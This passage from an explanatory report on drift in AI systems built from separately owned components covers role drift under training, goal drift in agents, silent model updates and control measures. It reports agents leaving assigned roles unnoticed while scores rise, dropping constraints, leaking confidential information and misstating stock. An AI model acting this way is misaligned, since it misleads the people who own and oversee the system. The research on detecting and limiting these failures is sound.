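Here $y_i^w$ and $y_i^l$ are component $i$'s outputs in the preferred and rejected runs, $p_i$ is its current probability of producing a given output from its input, and $\bar p_i$ is the same probability under the frozen copy. $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison. Because each component has its own term, training can adjust all of them even though they exchange text or captions.

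The credit problem remains, however, because training pushes each component towards what it did in the preferred run, even if it didn't affect the preference. These accidental pushes should largely cancel out over many comparisons.

This variant, SysDPO-Direct, needs a record of what the components passed to one another. A second variant, SysDPO-Sampling, generates a few likely intermediate outputs during training and so can use ordinary datasets of questions and ranked answers. Wang and colleagues tested the direct variant on a language model that wrote captions for an image generator, and the sampling variant on two small language models, the second of which refined the first one's answer:

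| Components trained | Image series in the right order | Answers preferred to the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32% | 12.8% |
| First only | 65% | 16.0% |
| Second only | 38% | 18.1% |
| Both, as a system | 73% | 19.8% |
| Both, separately | not tested | 16.6% |

Training both components together gave the best results, though the evidence for the language models is thin. Its lead of 3.2 points over separate training amounts to about six of the 193 test questions. For the images, generating four series without any training and keeping the best already put 67% in the right order. Wang and colleagues used the same automatic scorer to choose the best series, label the training data and judge the results.

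The partial results matter when owners can refuse to cooperate. The image system would have kept most of its improvement if the caption writer's owner alone had agreed to training, but it would have gained just six points if the image generator's owner alone had agreed.

### How a component can leave its role unnoticed

Optimas, SysDPO and difference rewards all judge a component by the final result. None of them checks whether the component still does the job it had in the design. This might matter in the purchasing assistant if A's component, tuned on the company's score, learns that slow offers usually turn out badly and starts to mark them down.

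| Offer | A before tuning | A after tuning | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 euros, nine days | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 440 euros, three days | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| 520 euros, tomorrow | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The assistant adds up the scores and buys the 440-euro offer both before and after tuning, so the company notices no change. The company then extends the deadline to ten days and informs B, which gives all three offers an 8. With A's original scores, the assistant would buy the 410-euro offer, which is now the right choice. With the tuned scores, it still buys the 440-euro offer, because A's component has taken over part of B's job and its scores still reflect the old deadline.

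Cao and colleagues found this kind of role drift in two systems of language models. In the first, a *decomposer* with 7 billion parameters reads a question and some passages and splits the question into simpler ones, which a much weaker *solver* with 0.5 billion parameters answers in order. The decomposer is supposed to write "#1" in place of the answer to the first question. For a question about the neighbours of the county that contains the town of Imperial, the first question from the trained decomposer was where Imperial is, but the next already named Pecos County. The decomposer had done that part of the solver's work by finding the county in the passages.

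The second system is their retrieval pipeline for yes-or-no questions. Its *reader*, the component that gives the answer, is supposed to rely on the passage that a fixed search program finds. But the search program sometimes returns the wrong passage, so the reader can earn the reward more reliably by answering from memory.

Cao and colleagues trained both systems by reinforcement learning on the correctness of the final answer, with and without Role Anchor, an extra penalty on changes in role behaviour. They also designed *probes*, tests of whether a component does its assigned job. They counted how many of the decomposer's questions contained an answer it should have left to the solver. To test the reader, they replaced its passage with one that implied the opposite answer. For example, if the new passage places Mount Diablo in Nevada instead of California, a reader that relies on the passage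 must change its answer about whether Mount Diablo is in the same state as another mountain.

| System | Measure | Without anchor | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposer | Correct final answers | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| | Questions containing an answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| | Correct without any passages | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Retrieval | Correct final answers | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| | Follows the swapped passage | 0.589 | 0.869 |
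| | Correct with an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |

Without the anchor, the share of the decomposer's questions that contained an answer rose from 0.14 to about 0.60 over ten passes through the training data. Most of the increase came after the fourth pass, when the share tripled in a single pass. The reader drifted more gradually, and by the end it followed the swapped passage little more often than the 0.506 expected of a reader that ignored passages. The final score kept improving in both systems, so an assembler that watched only this score would have concluded that training was succeeding.

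Cao and colleagues calculate that 86% of the decomposer system's apparent gain disappears when the anchor holds the decomposer to its role. The figure is uncertain, with a spread of 19 percentage points across three training runs, and calculating it from the average scores gives 82%. In a separate comparison of anchor strengths, the anchored system scored 0.35 at the same setting, which would mean that closer to two thirds of the gain disappears. The anchor may also have blocked some legitimate learning. Even so, much of the decomposer's improvement clearly came from answering questions it was supposed to pass on.

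### Role Anchor

Role Anchor uses the component's own behaviour before training as a description of its role. It compares the component's predictions under two prompts. The *role prompt* tells the decomposer to split the question and never to write an answer into a sub-question, while the *neutral prompt* asks for sub-questions without that prohibition. For each possible next token $v$ after the text so far, $h$, the effect of the role prompt is

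$$u(h,v)=\log p(v\mid h,\text{role})-\log p(v\mid h,\text{neutral})$$

Role Anchor takes the most likely tokens, subtracts their average effect from each one to get $\bar u$, and penalises the squared change since before training:

$$L_{\text{role}}=\text{average of }\left(\bar u_{\text{now}}(v)-\bar u_{\text{before}}(v)\right)^2$$

Training then maximises the reward minus $\lambda L_{\text{role}}$, summed over the components, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor. The anchor is meant to keep the role prompt pushing the component towards the same tokens, about as strongly as it did before training.

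With made-up probabilities, suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and the likely next tokens are "#1" and "Nepal".

| | Role prompt: "#1", "Nepal" | Neutral prompt: "#1", "Nepal" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0 |
| Role prompt has no effect | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.48 |
| More reliable under both prompts | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0 |
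| More leakage under both prompts | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.06, 0.72 | 0 |

Before training, the odds of "#1" over "Nepal" are four times as high under the role prompt as under the neutral prompt. The component is penalized if training removes this difference. It can still improve without penalty if training makes "#1" more likely under both prompts and the factor of four remains.

The last row shows a gap in the method. Even with the role prompt, the component has become three times as likely to write "Nepal" as "#1", but it receives no penalty because it has become even worse under the neutral prompt. This didn't happen in the experiments, where the anchored decomposer wrote answers into its questions about as rarely as before training. An assembler would still need a separate probe, because a low penalty does not prove that a component has kept its role.

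The anchor's strength affected the two systems differently. For the reader, a weak anchor of $\lambda=0.02$ raised the rate of following the swapped passage from 0.75 to 0.90, and stronger anchors added little. The weak anchor also appeared to raise the share of correct answers from 0.34 to 0.41, but the reader without an anchor scored 0.447 in the main experiment, so the apparent improvement may be due to variation between training runs. The decomposer almost always put fewer answers in its questions as the anchor got stronger. Its system's final score fell at middle strengths and partly recovered at the strongest.

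Cao and colleagues also examined the changes to the models' weights to see whether the anchor just slowed learning. They averaged the direction of the changes during the worst drift in unanchored training, and found that the anchored models hardly moved in that direction. This fits their view that the anchor blocks drift specifically. But the direction came from the unanchored runs, so it may include useful learning as well as drift.

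### Whether drift that raises the score does any harm

One could object that the assembler wants correct answers and role drift produces more of them. The decomposer was the stronger model and had read the passages, so perhaps it should have been answering the questions itself. Cao and colleagues reply that the design serves purposes the final score does not measure.

Their argument is convincing for the reader component. A company looks up information because it may have changed since the model's training, and the swap test imitates such a change. The anchored reader is 6.7 points less accurate on the original questions but 28 points more accurate when the facts change. On these figures, it would be the better choice if more than about one question in five concerned a changed fact. This is only a rough guide, because the swap test supplies a relevant passage and a real search may not find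 one. Prices and delivery times change often enough that the purchasing company would probably want the anchored reader.

The case is weaker for the decomposer. Cao and colleagues argue that proper sub-questions can go to several cheap solvers at once and that people can check the reasoning step by step, but they tested neither benefit. An assembler would have to value these benefits highly to accept a score of 0.297 when the drifted system scores 0.550. It might do better to buy a stronger solver, or to drop the solver and let the decomposer answer the whole question openly.

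Roles matter more when components have separate owners. If the decomposer does the solver's work unnoticed, the solver's owner may be paid or praised for copying, and the assembler may keep renewing a component it doesn't need. Replacing the solver with a better one would then bring little improvement, and the assembler could easily blame the new supplier. It would also be harder to tell who was responsible for a wrong answer.

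### Who could apply the anchor

The evidence comes from two systems of small models, with three training runs for each main comparison and test sets of 176 and 200 questions. It shows that role drift can be large and can go unnoticed in a final score, but not how common it is. The same researchers controlled every component, and they chose a weak solver to increase the pressure to drift. They studied drift during training, not goal drift while a finished system works on a task.

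Role Anchor also requires access that many owners will not give: trainable weights, a frozen copy of the model, and the probabilities of individual tokens under both prompts. An owner that sells only access to its model doesn't provide the weights and often doesn't provide the probabilities. The method doesn't apply to a search program that produces no probabilities, or to a system whose developers tune the role prompt itself.

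The owner could still apply the anchor, since the penalty depends only on its own component's predictions. But it might have little reason to do so if the assembler pays for correct final answers, because the anchor lowered the score in both experiments and so could lower the owner's income. The assembler could offer to pay for staying in role as well, but it would need role tests it can run from outside the component. Cao and colleagues' swap test is one example, because the assembler would only need to control the passage and see the reader's answer.

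## Drift during a long task and between tasks

An assembly's revealed objective can drift even when nobody is training the components. During a task, a component may keep working on an intermediate step that is no longer useful, leave out one of the task's conditions when passing it on, or copy mistakes from another component's records. Between tasks, a component's owner may replace it with one that behaves differently.

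### One condition through three hand-offs

Suppose the purchasing company needs twenty desk lamps by Friday and will buy only from a supplier with a safety certificate. For this order, the three components are language-model agents that work one after another. A's component searches for offers and sends a shortlist to B's component, which picks a lamp that will arrive on time and sends the order to C's component for payment.

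| Hand-off | What the message contains about the condition | What the receiving component does |
|---|---|---|
| Company to A | "No supplier without a safety certificate" | Finds a cheap supplier whose website advertises "certified quality" |
| A to B | "Certified: yes" | Compares delivery dates |
| B to C | Nothing, because the form only has fields for payee, amount and order number | Checks those three fields and pays |

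The supplier's certificate covers its office procedures, not electrical safety. The lamps arrive on Thursday at a good price, so the order looks like a success. If most orders go this way, the assistant is in effect pursuing low prices and punctual delivery without the safety condition.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. Each agent had its own private documents and credentials and could reach the others only by sending messages. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. One of the 20 types of failure the paper describes is *scope distortion*, in which an agent that delegates work drops, narrows or broadens a constraint such as a price ceiling or an approval requirement.

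In one run, a coordinating agent asked a legal specialist agent about a discount for a customer. The specialist approved it with conditions, including a 7% cap on price rises at renewal. The coordinator never forwarded the approval to the agent in charge of the customer database, so the final entry lacked the conditions. The run still scored 0.55 out of 1.

The entry "Certified: yes" stayed in the lamp order because B's component didn't check it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Even agents that noticed a contradiction often failed to act on it. In a simulated marketplace, an escrow agent saw that the buyer and seller had given different tracking numbers for a parcel. It still accepted the seller's claim that the delivery postcode was correct, although the seller's own records contradicted this. It kept holding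 the money when it should have refunded the buyer.

A good final score can hide such failures. In a dispute over a service contract, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome, even though the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault.

Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that these failures occur and give no general rates for them. They relied on automated tagging, which people checked where they could. One team wrote the instructions for all the agents, so the runs don't show how competing firms would instruct theirs. But the agents had separate information and sometimes opposed interests, so this is better evidence about separate ownership than most experiments provide.

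### How often roles and hand-offs fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, do give frequencies. They analysed 1,642 recorded runs of popular multi-agent systems and distinguished 14 types of failure. Eight of these concern roles, instructions or the passing of information:

| Failure | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Straying from the assigned task | 7.4% |
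| Going ahead without asking about something unclear | 6.8% |
| Losing earlier context | 2.8% |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Withholding relevant information | 0.8% |

Agents seldom stepped outside their roles, but fixing the roles in ChatDev, a simulated software company, raised its success rate by 9.4%. The table doesn't show how often a condition gets lost between agents. Someone classifying the lamp order could blame A's component for disobeying the specification, or B's for not asking what "certified" meant.

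The 0.8% figure for withholding information is probably too low for separately owned components, because the agents in these systems were meant to cooperate and had little reason to withhold anything from one another. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' commercial scenarios, by contrast, a merchant's agent with 40 tents in stock maintained that only two were available.

### When a subgoal takes over

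A single agent can also depart from its goal without a hand-off. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure of goal drift that later work builds on. The paper's agent manages a share portfolio with instructions to pursue one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The simulation offers low-emission shares and more profitable, high-emission ones, so the agent cannot pursue both low emissions and higher profit with the same purchase.

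In one test, the agent receives emails and news reports that favour the other goal, but no direct order to switch. In another, called *goal switching*, the agent has instructions to maximise profit until the firm manages five billion dollars and then to minimise emissions. This makes profit a subgoal, like collecting quotes for the purchasing assistant.

The score compares each test run with a *baseline* run, in which the agent has the same goal but no pressure or subgoal:

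$$GD_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\;\phi_b-\phi_e)$$

$\phi_b$ is the fraction of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in the baseline, and $\phi_e$ is the same fraction in the test. Suppose the purchasing assistant normally spends 95% of its lamp budget with certified suppliers, but only 70% after a week of emails complaining about costs. Its score would be 0.25. A second score, for *inaction*, measures how much of the portfolio still consists of shares from the profit phase that the agent should have sold, compared with the baseline.

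Arike and colleagues tested four models that newer ones have since replaced. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents under pressure had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if told to maximise profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 if told to minimise emissions. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only that goal reduced drift significantly in every model.

Those sentences were not enough in the goal-switching test. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of the four models to avoid substantial drift, and it kept buying the right shares even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for new purchases. This suggests that the purchasing company's assistant might stop choosing uncertified suppliers but leave its standing orders with them in place.

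Context length alone doesn't seem to explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests that models imitate the pattern of earlier replies in their context, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

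They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue runs that GPT-4o mini had started. For the first time, it put money into the wrong shares.

### Inheriting another component's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* turned this kind of takeover into its main experiment. It tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without extended reasoning, in the same stock-trading simulation. Its score describes the portfolio at each step, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero:

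$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\cdot\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

$B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in shares that fit the agent's goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in shares that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the total budget. An agent with all its money in the right shares scores 0, and one with all its money in the wrong shares scores 1. An agent with 75% in the right shares and 25% in the wrong ones scores 0.25.

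On their own, the newer models kept to the goal of maximising profit for 30 steps under pressure, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted towards environmental shares and let each model continue it for 10 more steps.

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning adopted the drift and generally made it worse. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and GPT-5-mini did so less reliably when the researchers removed a sentence stating that money already invested was also part of its budget.

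Goal switching made recovery harder. When the models took over from GPT-4o-mini after a 32-step subgoal phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares they had inherited.

Qwen3-235B was one of the models most prone to inheriting drift, even though it followed system instructions over contradictory user messages more often than any other model except the two from the GPT-5 family. A supplier's claim that its component reliably follows instructions is therefore weak evidence that the component will resist drift.

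The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to order a queue of patients, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had notable trouble. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. The stock-trading takeover under pressure used one particular run by GPT-4o-mini, so it shows that models can inherit drift, but not how often an ordinary transcript would cause it.

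The finding means that testing separately owned components one at a time may miss the problem. Owner B might test its component on clean inputs for months and find no drift. In use, the component might receive a long log in which A's component repeatedly describes uncertified purchases as bargains. Replacing A's model with a better one halfway through an order might not help if the new model continues from the old log.

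In the experiment, the new model took over the old one's place in the conversation, whereas in a typical assembly B's component would normally receive A's work as a message from another agent. B's component might be less inclined to imitate work that it could recognise as another agent's. But it could still build on A's mistakes if it accepted A's claims without checking them, as Shekkizhar and colleagues observed agents doing.

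### Steering a system back to its goal

Shen and colleagues try to correct drift while a task is still running. They give two examples from systems that search for answers to questions. In one, an agent has already found the actress it needs to identify but makes three more searches about the same film. In the other, an agent that verifies answers keeps rejecting good ones because its own job is to let through only answers that are beyond doubt.

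Their *steering agent* is a separate language model that reads the goal and the work so far. At each step it first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether intervening now would matter, and calculates a priority from the probabilities of the two answers:

$$v=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the priority is 0.75. The further the priority is above a chosen threshold, the more likely the agent is to intervene. To do so, it reasons at length and writes a short note for the next action. In a system of several agents, it reviews each hand-off and can attach a note or send the work back for revision. The quick judgement takes about 0.3 seconds and a full intervention about 30 seconds.

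To train the steering agent, Shen and colleagues returned to intermediate points in earlier runs and tried four interventions at each. They compared the final answers with those from runs that continued without intervention. The agent learned to use quick judgement to pick out points where intervening changed the result most, and longer reasoning to write notes that improved the result.

The method was tested on seven sets of questions, and answers were scored by how many words they shared with a reference answer. The multi-agent system had a planner, two searchers, a verifier and an agent that wrote the final answer.

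| System | No steering | Untrained steering | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, about one intervention per task | 42.7 | 44.5 | 49.4 |
| Five roles, intervening on about a quarter of turns | 42.5 | 41.4 | 46.4 |
| Five roles, steering at every hand-off | 42.5 | 35.3 | 47.8 |

An untrained supervisor made the five-role system worse, and when it had to steer at every hand-off, the system needed 24.1 turns per task instead of 9.2. Adding an untrained language model to watch the components could therefore make the purchasing company's system slower and its results worse. The trained version helped mainly with questions that required several pieces of evidence. With steering at every hand-off, scores on two of the three sets of simpler questions fell by about three points.

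These scores measure the quality of the answers, and reduced drift is only one possible reason they improved. The steering agent used a stronger model than the agents it supervised, so some of its notes may have supplied better search ideas. It also learned to judge quickly where an intervention would affect the result, which is not quite the same as recognising drift. However, using the same stronger model to plan beforehand or check afterwards helped less, so the timing probably mattered.

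An assembler could use this method without access to the components' weights, since the supervised models stayed frozen. A steering agent trained with one model also improved the scores of three others by 5.9 to 15.8 points. The agent needs to see only the goal and the work in progress, which the purchasing company can log. At the second hand-off of the lamp order, it could send A's shortlist back and ask for the certificate itself. But it would learn to do this only if its training reward included the safety condition. If the reward covered only price and delivery, it could learn to let such orders through faster.

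### Carrying an old goal into a new task

A system can also carry the goal of one task into the next. In another test from *Inherited Goal Drift*, an agent spent 15 steps maximising profit before the researchers changed its instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. The earlier conversation stayed in its context. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 switch too.

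The purchasing company could face the same problem if it introduced the certificate condition after months of orders without it. Starting each order with an empty history would avoid the problem, but the assistant would also forget which suppliers had delivered late.

New components can also cause problems. In one group of scenarios, Shekkizhar and colleagues had a team handle database requests while new specialist agents joined over time. Adding agents often disrupted previously working arrangements for sending work to the right specialist. This is one of very few measurements of how a whole system changes from task to task.

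### When an owner changes a component

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model sold as a service can change while its name stays the same. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the model but changes its delivery, for example by adjusting safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model, or redirects requests to another one. In both cases the provider decides alone, and the customer's system gets different results from the same request.

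An assembler can look for such changes by saving a set of requests and running them again later. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for comparing two consecutive versions of a system:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, refusing or referring it to a person. If the outcome changes for 14 of 200 saved orders, $D$ is 0.07. $D$ does not measure whether the changes are good or bad, so somebody has to inspect the 14 orders. It also would not count the order for uncertified lamps as a change if both versions placed an order and only the supplier differed.

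Even 0.07 may be due to chance, because language models often give different answers to the same question. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when they repeated a question. They also found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The company should therefore first run its saved orders twice on the same version to learn how much the results vary without an update.

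There are few measurements of unannounced changes, and the clearest concern single models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. *Auditing a Moving Target*, however, mentions a comparison in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 responded largely consistently to tests of 18 biases in managerial decisions.

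*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an especially abrupt change in how strongly a GPT-4o evaluator influenced agents that adapted to its judgements. The average measured influence was 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and exactly 0 in all eight runs in June, although the researchers had requested the same dated version of the model. They consider a silent update the only plausible explanation. A fault in the test could also produce zero every time, for example if the answer format changed slightly and their software could not read it. Even a small format change like that would be a serious problem for an assembler whose components depend on each other's output.

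A small manual test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) shows how an update can break an interface. The researchers gave several Claude models the same programming tasks. Database queries and login functions stayed stable across versions, but the output for tasks involving JSON, a structured data format that components often exchange, changed more. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in data that nobody had requested. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The researchers suspect a silent change in the infrastructure, but with so few attempts it could easily have been ordinary variation.

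None of these studies measured how a supplier's update changed the objective of an assembly with several owners. Updates would probably be harder to track in such an assembly, because each owner has its own schedule. If all three owners in the purchasing example updated once a month, the company would have a new combination of components every ten days on average. Its documents could go out of date just as quickly. As *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the model that a compliance document describes may not be the one that customers receive.

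If the company discovers in June that its assistant has been buying uncertified lamps, it may have trouble tracing the cause. A's owner may have updated its model, B's component may have learned the error from old logs, or the payment form may never have had a field for the certificate. The company can inspect the form and the logs itself. To test whether the model update was the cause, it would have to run the same orders on A's previous model, and perhaps only A's owner still has a copy.

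## What control over single components can hold fixed

The company would have fewer causes to trace if it had prevented some of the changes in the first place. It or the owners could fix a component's version, withdraw it, limit what it receives and may do, test it against a written specification, or anchor its role during training. These controls require different kinds of access, and all of them leave something free to move:

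| Control | Who can apply it | What it holds fixed | What can still move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing or pinning a version | The owner, or an assembler that holds a copy | The component's response to a given input, apart from random variation | Its inputs, its share of the decisions, and the outside world |
| Withdrawing the component | The owner or the assembler | The component's influence, at zero | The other components' shares and inputs |
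| Limiting inputs and permissions | The assembler, at the interface | The outer limits of what the component can see and do | Every choice within those limits |
| Testing against a written specification | Both, with different access | Nothing directly, though a failed test can block an update | Behaviour outside the tests |
| Anchoring the role during training | The owner | The role behaviour that the anchor measures | Behaviour it doesn't measure, and the system's use of the component |

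A company that runs A's model on its own computers can keep the March version for as long as it likes. If A hosts the model, the company depends on A's promise not to change it, and an unchanged version name is weak evidence that A has kept that promise. Keeping an old version also has drawbacks. It won't receive security fixes, and after a general price rise, an old price model may rate every fair offer as expensive.

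Withdrawing a component can affect the system more than any update. If Owner B withdraws, the arbiter has only A's scores, and the assistant buys the 410-euro paper, which arrives four days late. Removing FlexOlmo's news expert had little effect on other subjects, but the price and delivery components balance each other, so removing either one changes the system's objective. The company could at least make the assistant stop buying when a component is missing.

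Limits on permissions depend least on the owners. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes that every component run under machine-readable policies that define its allowed actions and safety limits. The company could let C's component pay only approved suppliers and at most 600 euros per order, and these limits would still apply after any update C made. However, a slow shift from the 440-euro offer to the 520-euro offer would stay within them. Limits on inputs can also make some kinds of bias harder. If B's component receives only the dispatch date, the distance and the carrier, it can't easily favour a supplier that pays B a commission.

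A written specification might require B's component to estimate the arrival date to within one day for 95% of orders. The company can check this against its own deliveries without seeing B's weights. But the test protects the company only if it can refuse an update that fails. If B changes a hosted model without asking, the company learns about the failure after the late deliveries.

Anchoring needs the most access, because only someone who trains the weights can use a method such as Role Anchor. The company can ask B to use such a method and then test the result.

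### Component terms and allocation terms

Even perfect control over every component would leave one source of drift, which a short derivation can illustrate. Its numbers are made up. Suppose an allocator gives each of the company's orders to one of several components, which then handles the whole order. Component $i$ handles a share $w_i$ of the orders, and each order it handles is worth $u_i$ to the company on average. The system's value per order is then

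$$V=\sum_i w_i u_i$$

If the shares change by $\Delta w_i$ and the values by $\Delta u_i$, the new value is $\sum_i (w_i+\Delta w_i)(u_i+\Delta u_i)$. Multiplying this out and subtracting the old value gives

$$\Delta V=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta u_i}_{\text{component term}}+\underbrace{\sum_i u_i\,\Delta w_i}_{\text{allocation term}}+\underbrace{\sum_i \Delta w_i\,\Delta u_i}_{\text{joint term}}$$

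Freezing the components sets every $\Delta u_i$ to zero. That removes the component term and the joint term, but the allocation term remains.

Suppose one component handles 80% of orders, each worth 1.0, and another handles 20%, each worth 0.4. The system's value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. If the shares later become 30% and 70%, the value falls to 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, a loss of about a third, though neither component has changed. The shares may have shifted because the allocator kept learning from a reward that favours the weaker component, or because it penalises higher prices and the weaker component's owner offered a discount.

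Improving a component doesn't necessarily prevent the loss. Suppose the owner of the weaker component had also raised that component's value from 0.4 to 0.6. The component term would add 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the joint term 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, but the allocation term would still subtract 0.30. The system's value would fall from 0.88 to 0.72. A company that tested only single components would find one unchanged and the other better, and would have no warning that its orders were getting worse.

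Because the shares always add up to 1, one component can gain share only if another loses it. The loss from the allocation term therefore can't exceed the share that moves multiplied by the gap between the best and worst components, which here is 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.30. If the company let at most a tenth of its orders move between components each month, it would lose at most 0.06 a month this way. This would give it time to notice the loss, but the cap would also delay a move to a better component.

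The assembler usually owns the allocator, so the allocation term is mostly the assembler's responsibility. Component owners can still influence that term through their prices, bids or scores.

### Where the sum breaks down

Because $u_i$ is an average, it depends on which orders the component gets as well as on the component itself, though the derivation treats it as a property of the component alone. Suppose the weaker component had been handling only urgent orders, worth 0.4 each, and would have earned 0.9 on ordinary ones. If the allocator now gives it ordinary orders equal to half of all orders, the system's value is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.83 instead of 0.58. The component's average has risen from 0.4 to about 0.76, even though its owner has kept the component fixed.

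So freezing a component fixes how it responds to an order, but not how much its average order is worth. If the extra orders had been unusually difficult and worth only 0.1 each, the system's value would have dropped to 0.43 instead of rising. Before moving half its orders, the company could test the effect by sending a small random sample of every kind of order to each component.

The sum can also fail when several components work on the same order. In the earlier example of difference rewards, A's component lowered the score on its own but raised it alongside B's, so it had no single value $u_i$. The company could restore the sum by treating each complete combination of versions as one unit, with its own share and average value. But three components with four versions each make 64 combinations, and when one combination's value falls, the company can no longer tell from the formula which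 owner's update was responsible.

Values can also depend on what happened earlier, because even a frozen model may inherit another agent's drift from a long log.

### Guarantees that combine

Software engineers have a stricter method for reasoning about parts, called *assume-guarantee* reasoning. Each component has a contract in two halves: an assumption $A$ about what it receives, and a guarantee $G$ about what it delivers whenever the assumption holds. Two contracts combine if the earlier component's guarantee implies the later component's assumption:

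$$\left(A_1\Rightarrow G_1\right),\;\left(G_1\Rightarrow A_2\right),\;\left(A_2\Rightarrow G_2\right)\quad\text{together give}\quad A_1\Rightarrow G_2$$

The order for desk lamps could have worked like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A (search) | The public register of certificates is available and correct | Every offer on the shortlist has a valid electrical safety certificate |
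| B (selection) | Every offer on the shortlist has such a certificate | The order goes to an offer on the shortlist that arrives by Friday |
| C (payment) | The order names an offer from the shortlist | The payment goes to that supplier and matches the order |

If all three contracts hold and the register is correct, the company pays for certified lamps that arrive on time. It doesn't need to know how the components work. Each owner can replace its component as long as the new version assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one.

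When components form a loop, their guarantees can be circular. Suppose A's shortlist is correct if B's feedback is, and B's feedback is correct if A's shortlist is. Both guarantees would hold even if the shortlist and the feedback were both wrong. Engineers avoid this problem by showing that each guarantee relies only on guarantees from earlier steps, starting from one that holds at the beginning.

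The combined guarantee also covers only what is written in the contracts. For example, nothing in the table stops the assistant from buying the most expensive certified lamps.

Learned components seldom meet the conditions of this method, because one can rarely guarantee that they will always behave as specified. Suppose each component meets its specification 95% of the time, provided the previous one has met its own. Three components in a row then all meet their specifications 86% of the time, and 20 in a row do so only 36% of the time.

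Even these figures are reliable only if the 95% applies to the inputs each component receives. Suppose B tests its component on 1,000 offers, 100 of them from overseas suppliers, and it gets 950 arrival dates right. Of the 50 errors, 40 are on overseas offers. Then A updates its component, which starts finding cheap overseas suppliers and sends B's component almost nothing but their offers. B's component still passes its test at 95%, but it is now wrong about roughly 40% of the offers it handles.

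B's figure depended on the assumption that the offers would resemble those in the test. No single offer can violate this assumption, so checking each message would not detect the problem. In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) discuss this kind of dependence as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a phrase from Sculley and colleagues' work on machine-learning systems. The paper's main target is the single model whose developers train everything together, but it also notes that upstream changes can shift the inputs of later parts and invalidate what those parts have learned.

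Guarantees combine best when an ordinary program enforces them. If the company's own code rejects every payment above 600 euros, the limit holds no matter how C's model behaves. The company could also itself look up each certificate number in the register, so it would no longer need A's component to be right about certificates.

### The case for explicit interfaces

Schuler and colleagues propose putting such checks at every boundary between components, which they call a *symbolic seam*. Data crosses the seam as an object with declared fields, types and ranges. The seam checks the object against a numbered version of the system's rules, returns a result, and records the version and evidence it used.

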